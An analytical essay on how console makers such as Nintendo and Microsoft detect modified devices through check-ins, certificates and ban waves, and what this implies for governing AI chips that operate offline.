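# Console ban waves and software licence check-ins as evidence on detecting offline circumvention

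## The problem of seeing a broken rule on a disconnected device

Game consoles, phones and much commercial software have built-in rules that the maker wants enforced after the sale. For example, a console should run only games that its maker has approved, and a program should stop when its licence expires. The device enforces these rules itself, usually with nobody watching. Circumvention means changing or deceiving a device or program so that it no longer enforces its maker's rule. A modified device is a console, computer or chip on which circumvention has succeeded. People have circumvented console locks since the 1980s. Once consoles went online, makers could examine a console when it connected and bar it from online services if it had been modified. It is harder to say how much a maker can learn about devices that do not connect, and this question now concerns people who want to build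 limits into AI chips.

### One console over a year

Suppose an owner alters a console on 1 January so that it runs copied games, plays on it offline all year, and connects it to the network on the following 1 January. What could the maker know on each day?

Before the alteration, the maker has the console's serial number in its production records and, if the console has ever been online, whatever data it sent, such as an account name, a software version and a date of last contact. On the day of the alteration, the check that should have stopped the copied game fails inside the disconnected console, so the maker receives nothing. Its records stay the same for the rest of the year. They would also stay the same if the console were broken, stored in a cupboard or kept in a house without broadband.

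The maker could try to treat staying offline as a sign of modification. Suppose 2% of consoles are modified and all of these stay offline, while 10% of unmodified consoles also stay offline for innocent reasons. Out of 1,000 consoles, 20 modified and 98 unmodified ones would be offline, so only about one in six offline consoles would be modified. If the maker punished everyone who stayed offline, it would mostly punish customers who had not modified their consoles.

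When the console reconnects on the last day, a broken rule may become visible, depending on what the console has kept. Microsoft says an average Xbox console generates about 8 megabytes of data a day, which it holds in a buffer and then sends. At that rate a year offline would produce nearly 3 gigabytes, and a console may well discard the older part. People who have reverse-engineered the Nintendo Switch's software describe similar stores. Switchbrew's *Error Upload services* describes a system service that reads error reports, including crash records, from the console and periodically uploads them. ZeldaMods' *Telemetry* lists the reports that one game, *Breath of the Wild*, saves on the Switch, including a field for total play time since the first launch. A field like that could report a year of offline play to a server in a single number. But owners can turn off the sending of error information,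 as Nintendo's *How to Opt-in or Opt-out of Sending Game Error Information* explains, so a lack of error reports is weak evidence that no rule was broken.

The maker may therefore learn which console this is, what it runs now, and perhaps some of what it ran before. The date of the alteration is harder to recover, because only the console's own logs could show it and the owner has had a year offline in which to alter them.

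A roughly similar real case appears in a forum thread that Irina (2020) started to ask what gets a Switch banned. Another member, AliceTheAlice, had used a modified Switch online for a year without trouble. On 3 June 2020 AliceTheAlice played a copied game with the Wi-Fi off, updated the console over the internet the next day, and was banned by 8 June. AliceTheAlice blamed a trace of the copied game left on the console, but this is a guess. Nothing in the thread comes from Nintendo, and something from the previous year online could also have caused the ban.

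### How a locked device enforces a rule

The check that failed in these stories relies on signed software. The maker holds a private key, a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each program it approves. The console uses the matching public key to confirm that the maker signed a program and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot produce new signatures with that key. The check needs no network, so a locked console stays locked when it is offline.

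A signature check is itself a program that someone could replace, so it has to be verified too. Makers use a chain of trust, in which software that has already passed verification authenticates each further piece before it runs (*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, 2017). XboxDevWiki's *Boot Process* describes how this works on the original Xbox. A small read-only memory inside one of the chips holds a key that unlocks a second start-up program. This program holds the key that unlocks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel runs only signed programs. If a signature is wrong, the console shows an error screen and halts.

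The chain has to begin with code that nothing earlier has checked. On the Xbox One, according to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, Microsoft burned that first code into the main chip and hardened it against an attacker who had physical access to the console. Older locks used no key. The one in the Nintendo Entertainment System worked only as long as its algorithm stayed secret. Prado explains in *Breaking the console* that a chip in the console compared its output with that of a matching chip in the cartridge, and reset the console whenever the two differed.

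Hardware can also hold a secret that distinguishes one machine from another. A server recognises a machine by its device certificate, a cryptographic credential unique to that machine. The Switch uses one when it requests access to Nintendo's services. Usually, the factory puts a private key in the chip, and the maker signs a statement that ties the matching public key to that machine. When the device connects, the server sends a fresh random number, the device signs it, and the server checks the result. The key is harder to copy than a serial number on the case because it must be extracted from the chip, and the scheme depends on that difficulty. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that an owner who could read a chip's key could load it onto a second chip, which would then answer in place of the first. The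 certificate also identifies only the machine, so a server needs further evidence to learn what software the machine is running.

### What circumvention changes

Circumvention breaks the chain at some link, and the owner then controls everything after it. The maker can usually fix a flaw late in the chain, such as one in a web browser, with an update. A flaw in the first link is much worse, because an attacker who controls the first start-up code controls the rest of the start-up, and the later cryptographic checks no longer protect anything. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) recounts how hacker groups studying the Switch began with its browser and operating system and later turned to this first code, which Nvidia had built into the console's main chip. Neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could change the code after manufacture.

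After the modification, the signatures are still mathematically sound, but the console no longer acts on them. The device certificate still works, the server still has its old records, and the console may go on writing logs. Those logs are weaker evidence, though, because the software that would report a modification now runs under the control of the person who made it. A report that shows no modification may have been altered. A report keeps some value if it comes from a part of the device that the attacker has not reached, or if the maker can compare it with its own records, such as which games an account has bought.

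### Silent enforcement, reports and check-ins

Under silent local enforcement, the device applies the rule itself and sends no report, as when a console with no network checks a signature. Under reported compliance, the device or its owner regularly sends evidence of compliance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions a commercial example of each, though not to illustrate this distinction. Mechanisms in the iPhone's chips stop anyone from installing unauthorised applications. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

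Apple does not automatically find out when someone breaks a lock on an iPhone, but if one of Google's chips returns a bad answer, or no answer, Google has something to investigate. Hearing nothing from a device is stronger evidence of a problem when a report was due, and this is the main thing a maker gains by requiring reports.

A check-in is a contact between a device and a server in which the server can verify, record, renew or refuse something. It doesn't have to include a report on whether the rule was broken. For example, a program may contact the server only to renew its licence token, a signed permission to run that may expire, and the server may renew it without examining the device.

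How soon check-ins expose a violation depends on how often they happen and how thorough they are. If a device must connect every *T* days, each check-in catches a violation with probability *p*, and the violation begins at a random moment, the maker finds out after an average of *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) days. For check-ins every 30 days that catch half of all violations, this comes to 45 days. The delay is probably longer in real systems, because the formula assumes that check-ins are independent, and a disguise that passes one check is likely to pass the next identical one. If a console never connects, the delay has no upper limit.

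### Detection, denial and deterrence

Detection means the maker learns that a violation occurred. Denial means the device stops working or connecting, whether or not anyone learns why. Deterrence means the owner obeys the rule for fear of the consequences.

People confuse detection, denial of service and deterrence because the best-known penalty, the console ban, combines them. In a console ban, the maker refuses online services to one identified machine. Nintendo's *Error Codes* says that either of two codes on a Switch means the console is permanently barred from connecting because of a breach of the user agreements. Nintendo believes it has detected a breach, denies service, and may deter other owners who hear of the ban. The banned machine usually still works offline. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* described banned consoles that still played games offline and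 stayed banned after a factory reset, which is consistent with the maker storing the ban on its own servers.

Detection and denial can also each occur without the other. A maker that detects altered software in January but waits until March to issue many bans together, in a ban wave, has had two months of detection without denial.

The PlayStation 5 provided an example of denial without detection in October 2026. SecurityDog (2026), in *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?*, reported that Sony's network apparently now refused sign-in to a console with system version 14.00 and required 14.10, though Sony had not confirmed this. The known modifications worked only up to 14.00. A version floor is the oldest system software with which a device may still use the maker's network. It shuts out every console below it, so Sony need not find out which ones have been modified.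 Denial can also affect people who have broken no rule. Tom's Hardware reported that during an Xbox outage, a fault stopped consoles from correctly using the game permissions saved on them for offline play.

Harper (2026) illustrates deterrence in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* by telling readers to think twice about modifying a PlayStation 5 if they want to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to observe. An owner who heeds the warning goes on connecting as before, so the maker cannot tell them apart from a customer who was never tempted. Another owner may modify the console anyway and keep it offline because of the same warning, so the maker can no longer see it. The threat of losing online services also does little to deter owners who do not use them.

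Detection does not require a network. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-evident if it does not prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Console makers do not send inspectors to customers' homes, so in practice they rely mainly on the network connection for detection.

### Why the question arises for AI chips

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in mechanisms that restrict or verify where, by whom or for what it is used, and some proposals would have the chip enforce its limits without reporting to anyone. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes both a location check, in which distant servers exchange signals with each chip, and a cap on fast links between chips, which could work without any reports. The case against reporting is largely about privacy. O'Gara and colleagues write that companies fear reports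 would leak trade secrets and that governments are even more sensitive about their own computing. Some developers also want to cut their machines off from outside networks for security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a way to make reports less revealing, in which a processor beside the AI chip could help prove that a training run stayed under a limit without disclosing the exact amount of computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nevertheless holds that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a compromise in which the chip checks licences offline and the owner renews them from time to time, but concedes that no mechanism is invulnerable. If a limit failed on a chip that doesn't report, its designers' records could look exactly as they did before, like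 the console maker's in the middle of that year.

### Four kinds of evidence

Consoles and licensed software provide four kinds of evidence on how much a maker can see. One is reverse engineering, in which outsiders take a device's software apart and watch its traffic. This can establish what a console is able to send and what a server is able to check. Outsiders can learn what the maker does with the data afterwards only if the maker discloses it or reveals it through its actions.

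Ban records can show that a maker acted against particular machines and sometimes how long it waited. They include only consoles that connected, so we cannot use them to calculate the share of all modified consoles that the maker caught. Some entries may also be false positives, meaning unmodified devices or honest users whom the maker treated as violators.

Surveys, forum posts and the habits of people with modified devices can indicate how many of them stay offline, for how long, and what they give up by doing so. But people who break rules have reasons to keep quiet about it, and those who post may differ from those who do not.

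Unlike the other methods, licence expiry does not require the maker to find rule-breakers. Software that must renew its permission stops working if it stays offline too long, provided the expiry check still works. The record of such software is evidence of how well a deadline limits offline use and how often it locks out honest customers. But when a program stops, the maker cannot tell from this whether the user was a pirate or a customer whose connection failed.

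## What a console reveals when it reconnects

The most useful evidence from reverse engineering concerns the Nintendo Switch. In June 2018 a hacker known as SciresM explained on Reddit how the Switch gets permission to play a game online. Game Developer's *Following hardware exploit, Nintendo bans Switch consoles with pirated games* (2018) covered the post about two months after news broke of the unpatchable flaw in the Switch's start-up code. Some owners hoped the flaw would let them play games for free, but SciresM advised them not to pirate any, because Nintendo could recognise a copied game once its player went online.

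### Four steps to an online game

NintendoSoup's *Hacker Strongly Warns Nintendo Switch Owners Not To Pirate Games* lists four steps the console goes through when someone tries to play online. The console first contacts a Nintendo test server to check that its internet connection works.

The console then presents its device certificate to request a device token, a temporary pass for that one machine. According to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is "Unstoppable" – Until People Go Online*, the factory burns this certificate into an isolated security area of every Switch. Nintendo can tell which Switch made a request, which it could not do with its earlier handheld, the 3DS. It can then block a single certificate and shut that console out of its whole network.

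Pretendo Network, a volunteer project that documents Nintendo's servers and builds replacements for them, lists the replies a console can receive at this point. One means that Nintendo has banned the device, and another means that the console needs a system update because its software is older than the minimum version Nintendo accepts. A device token lasts 24 hours, so a console in regular online use has to check in about once a day, and Nintendo can refuse the console each time.

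In the third step, the console authorises the player's Nintendo account. In the fourth, it requests an application token, a pass for the particular game that is also valid for 24 hours. The console cannot reach that game's servers without one. At this step it must send evidence that the player has a genuine copy, and the evidence differs between cartridges and downloads.

### Cartridges and downloads

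Every Switch cartridge carries its own certificate, containing a signature from Nintendo and some encrypted data. The console sends this certificate with its request, and the server can check that Nintendo signed it and that it belongs to the game in question. On the 3DS, people could use one game's identifying data for another. SciresM, quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch*, said the Switch had solved this problem.

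The certificate identifies a cartridge but not its rightful user, because people lend cartridges and sell them second-hand. If a buyer redeems the game's loyalty points, this links the certificate to a Nintendo account, but a different account might legitimately use the same cartridge a month later.

When someone buys a downloadable game, Nintendo records the buyer's account and the console the game is for in a ticket, a signed proof of purchase stored with the game. When a console asks for an application token, the server can check whether the console and account in the ticket match the console connecting and the account signing in. A ticket copied to a stranger's console fails both checks, and the stranger cannot forge a new one without Nintendo's private key.

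Nintendo can therefore detect a copied download the first time a single console connects, whereas a copied cartridge certificate passes the same signature check as the original. SciresM wrote that Nintendo "perfectly prevents online piracy" of downloads, a claim that covers only online play. Pretendo Network's notes on the game-token server support this claim. According to the notes, from system version 5.0.0, a console without a valid ticket for a downloaded game declares this in its request and is banned for it. A modified console could omit the declaration, but it would then have to supply a ticket it does not have.

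Nintendo soon acted against cartridges too. Within days of the first post, Nintendo Insider reported that SciresM had confirmation of bans on cartridge certificates. A console that tried to go online with a banned certificate received a separate error code, and Pretendo Network's list of server replies includes a message that the "ROM ID" (the identifier of the game copy) has been banned. These codes are stronger evidence than the original post because they show that Nintendo had built a way to refuse an individual cartridge and was using it. They don't show why Nintendo chose those certificates. Because the ban applies to the certificate, it would shut out the original cartridge and all its copies, even if someone had since sold the original to an honest buyer.

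### What outsiders could see

SciresM could not observe the decisions made on Nintendo's servers. SciresM wrote that players of copied downloads would be banned immediately, and supported the claim by saying that was how SciresM would have designed the system. This is a good engineer's inference, but the news reports mostly repeated it as fact. NintendoSoup was more careful, and wrote that Nintendo could ban every such player automatically if it chose.

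Parts of the console were also closed to outsiders. In *Nintendo Switch RSA-PKCS#1 Public Key Recovery*, written some months before the Reddit post, SciresM described searching the operating system for the code that checks cartridge certificates and finding none. The check seemed to happen in a separate chip that reads the cartridges and runs its own encrypted software, and SciresM had made no progress in understanding that chip. Nobody outside Nintendo could say what the encrypted part of a certificate contained. Pretendo Network's notes also list 25 error codes from the device-token server but leave 17 unexplained. One of the explained codes carries a message that the device might be broken, although the notes describe it as a ban.

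The account also describes the Switch as it was in mid-2018, and Nintendo has changed the procedure several times since then. Before version 5.0.0 a console only reported which system software it was running. From 5.0.0 it had to answer a challenge using a secret key that came with the software, which stopped people from claiming to run versions that Nintendo had not released. From 9.0.0 the server also required cryptographic proof that a cartridge was in the slot, so a copy of the certificate alone was no longer enough. The volunteer who documented this proof says they do not know how the console calculates it. From 15.0.0 the console sent a token from another Nintendo server instead of the ticket for a download. Nintendo redesigned the cartridge challenge in 19.0.0, and in 20.0.0 it moved the game-token server and began to require the device certificate there too.

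NintendoClients' *Module: nintendo.switch.aauth* documents a software library for contacting these servers. The library still includes a cartridge challenge and supports versions up to 22.1.0. So the device token and game token are still in use, but the evidence a console must produce to get them has become harder to fake.

### One cartridge on 1,000 consoles

Suppose someone copies one cartridge, including its certificate, to 1,000 consoles and stops using the original, and that the copies pass every check on the cartridge itself. The number of these consoles that go online with the game determines what the server can infer.

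If none of them do, the server receives nothing. Its records show one certificate that Nintendo issued and perhaps one account that redeemed points for it.

If a console connects, the server receives a genuine certificate for the right game from that console alone. The account may differ from the one that redeemed the points, but that also happens after a game is resold. Nintendo has no good reason to suspect this player.

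If two consoles connect with the same cartridge certificate, there is an innocent explanation when the second appears weeks after the first, since the cartridge could have changed hands. Two application tokens on the same day don't prove copying either, because each token lasts 24 hours and one friend could hand the cartridge to another in that time. But if both consoles are playing at the same moment, at least one of them has a copy, because a cartridge can only be in one slot at a time. The certificate doesn't identify which console has the copy.

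How soon this happens depends on chance. If each connected console plays online for one hour a day, starting at a random time, the probability that *n* consoles get through a day with no overlap is (1 − *n*/24)^(*n*−1), for *n* up to 24. Two consoles overlap on one day in 12, so Nintendo would wait 12 days on average for the first clear proof. With ten consoles, at least two overlap on more than 99% of days. If all 1,000 connect, about 42 are playing at any moment on average. Real players would probably overlap sooner, because many play in the evening.

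A more exact copy does not help the pirate here. The signature shows that Nintendo issued the certificate, and it remains valid however many times someone copies it. The copies are detectable because there are too many of them, and only the server, which receives requests from all the consoles, can count them. A single console cannot discover this by inspecting its own cartridge.

The count covers only the consoles that connect, though. If 10 of the 1,000 go online, Nintendo soon learns that copies exist, but it receives the same data as if only 10 existed. If Nintendo then bans the certificate, the other 990 lose the chance to play that game online later, which their owners may not mind.

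Duplicate detection can also lead to a ban for an honest buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 owner after they played used Switch 1 games* describes a person who bought four used cartridges through Facebook Marketplace in 2025, installed updates for them, and found the next day that Nintendo had restricted the console. Nintendo's support staff lifted the ban after the buyer sent photographs of the cartridges and the listing. According to Notebookcheck, Nintendo explained that a previous owner had copied the cartridges. The account comes from the buyer, but it fits the example above: the server had detected a duplicate, but the certificate didn't show who had made it, so Nintendo needed outside evidence to clear the buyer.

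Nintendo has not said what triggers such a ban. SlashGear's *Will Nintendo Ban You For Using MIG-Switch?* argues that any check on repeated certificates has to allow for lending and resale, which makes simultaneous use the most likely trigger. (The MIG-Switch is a reprogrammable cartridge that mimics a real one and can hold many games.) But in June 2025, Android Authority reported bans on Switch 2 owners who said they had used such a cartridge only for copies of games they owned. If nobody else was using those games' certificates, Nintendo may have been detecting the reprogrammable cartridge itself. One owner posted a photograph of the games with a handwritten note, but this doesn't rule out a duplicate certificate, because a second-hand game may have been copied before its present owner bought it.

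### Four types of signal

When a console reconnects, its maker can receive four types of evidence. The first is a cloned or invalid identity, such as a duplicated cartridge certificate or a download ticket issued to another console. The second is a measurement of the console's present state, such as a test of whether its disc drive behaves normally. The third is a set of records that the console stored while offline and uploads later. The fourth is activity that would be impossible without circumvention, such as playing a game that nobody can buy yet.

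Identity cloning happened on a much larger scale on the Xbox 360 than in the cartridge example. Eaton (2023) analysed the console's hard drive check in *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine*. Microsoft charged $99 for a 20-gigabyte drive at the 2005 launch, when an 80-gigabyte PC drive cost $57, so owners had a reason to look for a substitute. Each genuine drive held a unique block of signed data that included its serial number and model. Owners could not forge a new block, but they could make an ordinary drive impersonate a genuine one, and many used the same published block.

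This worked on the console, which could not detect that other consoles were using the same identity. But while a console was connected to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, it periodically sent Microsoft information from that block. A few consoles reporting the same drive would be normal, since people moved drives between machines. Eaton estimates that Microsoft would have seen tens of thousands of consoles reporting the same drive.

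Microsoft collected a signal that would have identified violators with very little doubt, and it could have banned these consoles. Eaton found no evidence that it ever did, and many violators apparently kept their access to Xbox Live. The company may have decided that cheap storage was not worth a ban, or it may never have checked the signal. Either way, a ban policy can't be inferred from a reverse-engineered protocol alone.

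### Measuring the device's present state

Microsoft did act against modified Xbox 360 disc drives. The console relied on the drive to tell original discs from copies, and the early drives ran unencrypted software that people could replace. According to CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Xbox LIVE* (2007), Microsoft announced in May 2007 that consoles it had detected as modified would receive an error code when they tried to connect. Owners kept their accounts and could use them from another console. Microsoft did not explain how it detected the modification. Members of a forum for console modifiers said the bans hit altered drives from both of Microsoft's suppliers, whichever version of the altered software they ran.

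GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus: The Fight Against Console Piracy*, apparently from autumn 2011, describes a later round in more detail. About 11 months earlier, Microsoft had introduced checks called AP2.5. They added a test when a game started, and for popular online games such as *Call of Duty: Black Ops*, Microsoft sent new tests to connected consoles from time to time. A home-made disc cannot reproduce every physical feature of a factory-pressed one, so the altered drive had to fake the right response to each test. If Microsoft tested a feature the pirates had not prepared for, the drive responded wrongly and the console was typically marked for a ban.

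The advantage ended when pirates released new drive software that passed the start-up test and built the answers to the newer online tests into later copies of the games. A test of this kind can catch people when it is new, but a modified drive can repeat the correct answer once someone has recorded it.

AP2.5 also produced false positives. Stephen Toulouse, Microsoft's head of policy and enforcement for the service, acknowledged that the company had banned consoles wrongly marked as having modified drives. Microsoft lifted those bans after the owners ran a campaign involving the BBC consumer programme *Watchdog*. The article does not say what went wrong, but a worn disc or a failing drive might also produce abnormal responses. Identity checks are less prone to this problem because wear does not affect the validity of a signature.

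Microsoft could also undo modifications without first identifying who had made them. According to GamesIndustry.biz, a system update in the summer of that year rewrote the drive's software and restored altered drives to their factory state. Their owners had to open the consoles and modify the drives again.

The Switch's later proof that a cartridge is in the slot also measures the console's present state, as does its system version challenge. Neither is a full inspection. A console that answers the version challenge has shown that it holds the right key, but its other software may still be modified.

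### Records stored while offline

A check of a console's present state cannot show what it did in the past, so the maker also needs records, and the Switch keeps some. Besides the error reports described earlier, Switchbrew's *BCAT services* describes a service that periodically uploads "play reports". Each report includes fields for the application, the event, the player's network account and the system version, and two fields for the time. The names of the time fields suggest that one comes from the console's own clock and the other from a network clock. If so, Nintendo might be able to notice when an owner had changed the date on a console.

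*Breath of the Wild* saves detailed reports through this service. ZeldaMods lists fields for the player's position on the map, the version of the game and of any extra content, and the time since the game was last started. Such a report could in principle show that a console was running a particular game at a particular hour while it was still offline. To tell whether the game was an unauthorised copy, Nintendo would have to compare the report with something else, such as purchase records or a release date, because a legitimate owner playing offline would generate the same report.

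There is little evidence that a console maker has banned anyone based on such records. GamesRadar's *Play Halo 3 early, get banned?* (2007) repeated unconfirmed reports that Microsoft would detect early play of *Halo 3*, even offline. The article joked that the console would do this by magic and gave no actual mechanism.

A better-documented case comes from November 2016, when copies of *Pokémon Sun* and *Pokémon Moon* circulated online before their release. Nintendo's statement, printed in Kotaku's *Players Who Pirated Pokémon Sun and Moon Say Nintendo Is Banning Them*, said that it had banned 3DS systems for using unauthorised games and connecting to the official game servers, which Nintendo could observe directly. The statement also said that the banned systems "stored the unauthorized game code", but this doesn't establish that Nintendo searched the consoles' contents. Allen's *Nintendo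 Bans Pokémon Pirates on 3DS*, written the day before the release, reported that people who had played only offline noticed no ill effects, though some of their consoles may not have reconnected by then. The Switch stores and uploads records of play, but we don't know of a confirmed ban that rested on them.

### Games that nobody should have yet

The *Pokémon* case also shows behaviour that should be impossible on an uncompromised device. If a console plays a game online on Monday and the game doesn't go on sale until that Friday, the maker can tell that something is wrong without inspecting the console. Microsoft has used this reasoning repeatedly. GameSpot's *Microsoft banning Halo: Reach pirates* described a leaked policy document from 2010 that gave "prerelease title play" as the ground for a permanent suspension. Two years later, players of a leaked copy of *Halo 4* received emails with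 nearly the same wording. Microsoft said it might ban accounts, consoles or both, according to Engadget's *Halo 4 pirates being banned from Xbox Live* (2012).

Kotaku's *Play Halo 4 Early, Get Banned From Xbox Live. Forever* explained that a player who has the game before release probably has a pirated copy, and that a console running a pirated copy must have been modified. Journalists and others in the industry also receive games early, so Microsoft kept lists of people to exempt.

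Playing a game before its release date proves piracy only if honest customers cannot have it yet. In September 2007 the British retailer Argos mistakenly let some customers collect *Halo 3* early. Reports spread that Microsoft would ban anyone who played it, but Engadget's *Halo 3 street date broken, players will NOT be banned* (2007) later relayed news that Microsoft had retreated and that the bans applied only to its own employees. GamingBolt's *Halo 4 Is Banning Users Across Xbox Live, Launch Playlist Gets Detailed* (2012) reported that some people playing *Halo 4* shortly before its release in November 2012 were banned by accident, and that the game's official account blamed a technical glitch.

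Nintendo seems to have avoided this mistake with *Pokémon*. Stevivor's *Pokémon Sun and Moon: Those using ROMs receiving harsh bans* said that owners of legitimate early copies were unaffected. If so, Nintendo was probably checking something about the copy as well as the date, though it has not said what.

### Which signals survive when the owner controls the software

The owner of a modified console can alter its reports, and infected computers pose the same problem for people who secure office networks. In *NEA Asokan Attack Analysis*, a document from the body that sets internet standards, Salowey and Hanna (2012) concede that a computer can easily give false information about its condition, but add that defences exist. In a later draft on the same subject, Haynes warns that an infected computer may misreport its identity and the software it runs.

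The most reliable signals are those the server can check against its own records. Besides purchases, Nintendo knows which certificates it signed, which devices it has banned and when a game goes on sale. It can also count how many consoles present the same certificate. A modified console can send a different certificate or none, but it cannot make a new valid one or remove another console's request from the server's records. Copying a whole console's identity has the same problem as copying a cartridge, because two machines would then present the same device certificate.

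Server records can still be wrong. In September 2026, Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* reported that customer support had attributed a batch of mistaken bans to a server error. Gear Live (2026) traced that explanation to individual owners' accounts of what support had told them.

Measurements of the console's present state are reliable only if a correct answer requires something the owner's software cannot supply. The Xbox 360's disc tests failed once altered drives could supply the correct answers. The Switch's cartridge challenge may be stronger because it involves the chip that SciresM could not get into, and an owner who controls the main operating system does not necessarily control that chip. But the owner could instead use a device that imitates a cartridge, and the chip may then correctly report that something in the slot has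 given the right answer.

Stored logs are the weakest of the four. A log entry for a copied game is fairly good evidence that the console ran it, because few owners would invent such an entry, though a previous owner may have played the game. A log with no such entry is much weaker evidence of honesty, since the owner could have deleted it.

This makes it hard for a maker to find out what a console did during a year offline. The strong checks on certificates and tickets happen when a player tries to take a particular game online. If the copied games never go online, the server does not receive their certificates, and the console can get its device token and sign in to an account like any other customer's console. The maker then has only the stored logs as evidence.

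## What the ban waves recorded

Many owners of modified consoles went online with copied games, and console makers banned them in large numbers. The best-documented wave of bans is Microsoft's in November 2009, against owners of modified Xbox 360s.

### The Xbox 360 bans of November 2009

A year earlier, on 13 November 2008, Microsoft warned that anyone who modified a console to play copied games would lose access to Xbox Live permanently, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*. Larry Hryb, Xbox Live's director of programming, wrote the warning, which MCV printed, because owners were asking about bans that had already happened. He said Microsoft had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles. MCV added that Microsoft checked every console at log-in and banned it if its specifications had changed since the last log-in, but gave no source for this.

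*Law Firm Proposes Class-Action Suit for Blocked Xbox Live Users* (Eddy, 2009) reports that Hryb posted again on 4 November 2009 to say that Microsoft was banning modified consoles. *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, one of the year's most eagerly awaited games, went on sale six days later.

The BBC's *Xbox user* describes Raz, a 25-year-old who played every day and admitted to using pirated games. On the day a new game was released, Raz loaded it, signed in and read that Microsoft had banned the console. Raz said there had been no warnings and that nobody had heard of a ban in two years. But Microsoft had published two warnings and carried out a ban wave only twelve months before, so a daily player with good reason to worry about a ban had missed a threat that the company considered well publicised.

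The bans were probably spread out over time, although some newspapers described them as happening all at once on launch day. Kotaku wrote that they came before the game's release and followed similar bans around *Halo 3: ODST*, which had come out less than two months earlier. On 12 November, AFP's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players* (2009) quoted a seller whose console Microsoft had banned the week before. The Register could not establish whether Microsoft had made the bans over a few days or over Xbox Live's seven years. MCV cited a *Guardian* report that Microsoft carried out such a sweep every November. The wave may therefore have been the peak of banning that went on all year.

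AFP thought people playing *Modern Warfare 2* online before its release had helped trigger the crackdown. Microsoft didn't confirm this, but told customers it would take no action against anyone who had bought a retail copy and played it on an unmodified console.

### Where the figure of a million came from

Microsoft said only that it had banned "a small percentage" of its more than 20 million members. The Register reported that a figure of 600,000 bans was circulating online and found it plausible, since it would be 3% of the membership. GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* cited a higher estimate of 5% from the magazine *InformationWeek*.

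Both numbers seem to go back to one anonymous call-centre worker. A reader called shadowbird replied to Chalk's *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users* with the text of a blog post from 9 November. The blogger had talked to a friend at a call centre for Xbox 360 customers. The friend said that Microsoft had so far disabled 600,000 accounts in the United States and Canada, and that staff had instructions to push for a million by the end of the holidays.

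Shadowbird was sure that *InformationWeek* had used this post. That isn't proven, but the post contains both numbers that the press later printed. If shadowbird was right, reporters turned a target of a million bans into an estimate of bans already made. The 600,000 figure is not much more reliable, because a call-centre worker has no obvious way to know how many consoles Microsoft has banned. A quota for bans would also be strange, because the number depends on how many modified consoles connect.

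Marc Whitten, the general manager of Xbox Live, rejected the higher figure in a GamesBeat interview, *Microsoft's Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*. "It wasn't a million people," he said, blaming a single news source. His denial is consistent with a total of 600,000 or 900,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that Microsoft had denied the million without giving its own number. EFF still thought the total was large, judging by how many banned consoles were for sale.

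Other estimates are lower. Whitten's interviewer recalled that perhaps 1 or 2% of people had used modified machines in earlier years. Takahashi, in *Microsoft boots lots of Xbox 360 "modders" from Xbox Live*, put the share of players banned on the original Xbox at about 1%. One to two percent of 20 million would be 200,000 to 400,000. AbingtonIP, a law firm that was looking for banned owners to represent and so had an incentive to give a high figure, wrote of "tens of thousands".

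So the true number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Despite Microsoft's denial, The Register's *Microsoft stands tall over Xbox Live lawsuit threat* (2009), published four days after the interview, still gave the total as roughly a million.

### What a banned console could still do

Microsoft banned Xbox 360 consoles for their ability to play pirated discs. A banned console still worked offline, and Game Developer reported that it could still play those discs.

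The ban took away more than online matches. Owners also lost Netflix, which had nothing to do with copied games. An angry customer quoted in E-Commerce Times could no longer stream media from a PC in the same house. A post in the forum thread *Banned XBox360 Hard Drive* lists the same loss, says that banned consoles could no longer install games on the hard drive, and warns that downloaded games might become corrupted on the banned machine. The owner could move those downloads to a new console, but only once every 12 months. If the post is right, the ban changed how the console behaved even when it was disconnected, presumably because it had received an instruction at its last check-in. A console that had never gone online would have kept all these functions.

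Many owners tried to sell their banned consoles. GameSpot relayed a count of 74 modified and banned consoles on the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Several of the advertisements included a "burnt" copy of *Modern Warfare 2* and were posted before the game went on sale, which is fairly good evidence that Microsoft had caught real pirates. Alexander (2009), in *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans*, found similar listings in New York. Sellers who did not mention the ban cannot be counted.

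AbingtonIP argued that Microsoft had deliberately delayed the bans until owners of modified consoles had paid for the new games and for their subscriptions, because earlier bans would have cost it those sales. AbingtonIP also complained that the ban had hit many people who had nothing to do with piracy. GameSpot's *Xbox Live ban class-action suit being mulled* noted that AbingtonIP had not yet filed a complaint and was still asking banned owners to fill in a form. Microsoft replied that it was "well within its legal rights".

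The dates only partly support the firm. Microsoft announced bans on 4 November, but if it had wanted to collect the money for *Modern Warfare 2* first, it would have done better to wait until after the game's release on the 10th. The argument works better for *Halo 3: ODST*, which Microsoft published itself. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans 'Modded' XBoxes from XBox Live*, a post on a law review's blog, estimated that refunding one game to each banned owner would cost $30–50 million, and called such a court order unlikely. To join the suit, owners would also have had to admit to modifying their consoles.

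### Why makers ban in waves

A maker that detects a modified console could ban it the same day. The three common explanations for waiting are that delay hides which signal revealed the modification, lets the maker collect more cases before word gets out, and lets it time the bans for the most effect.

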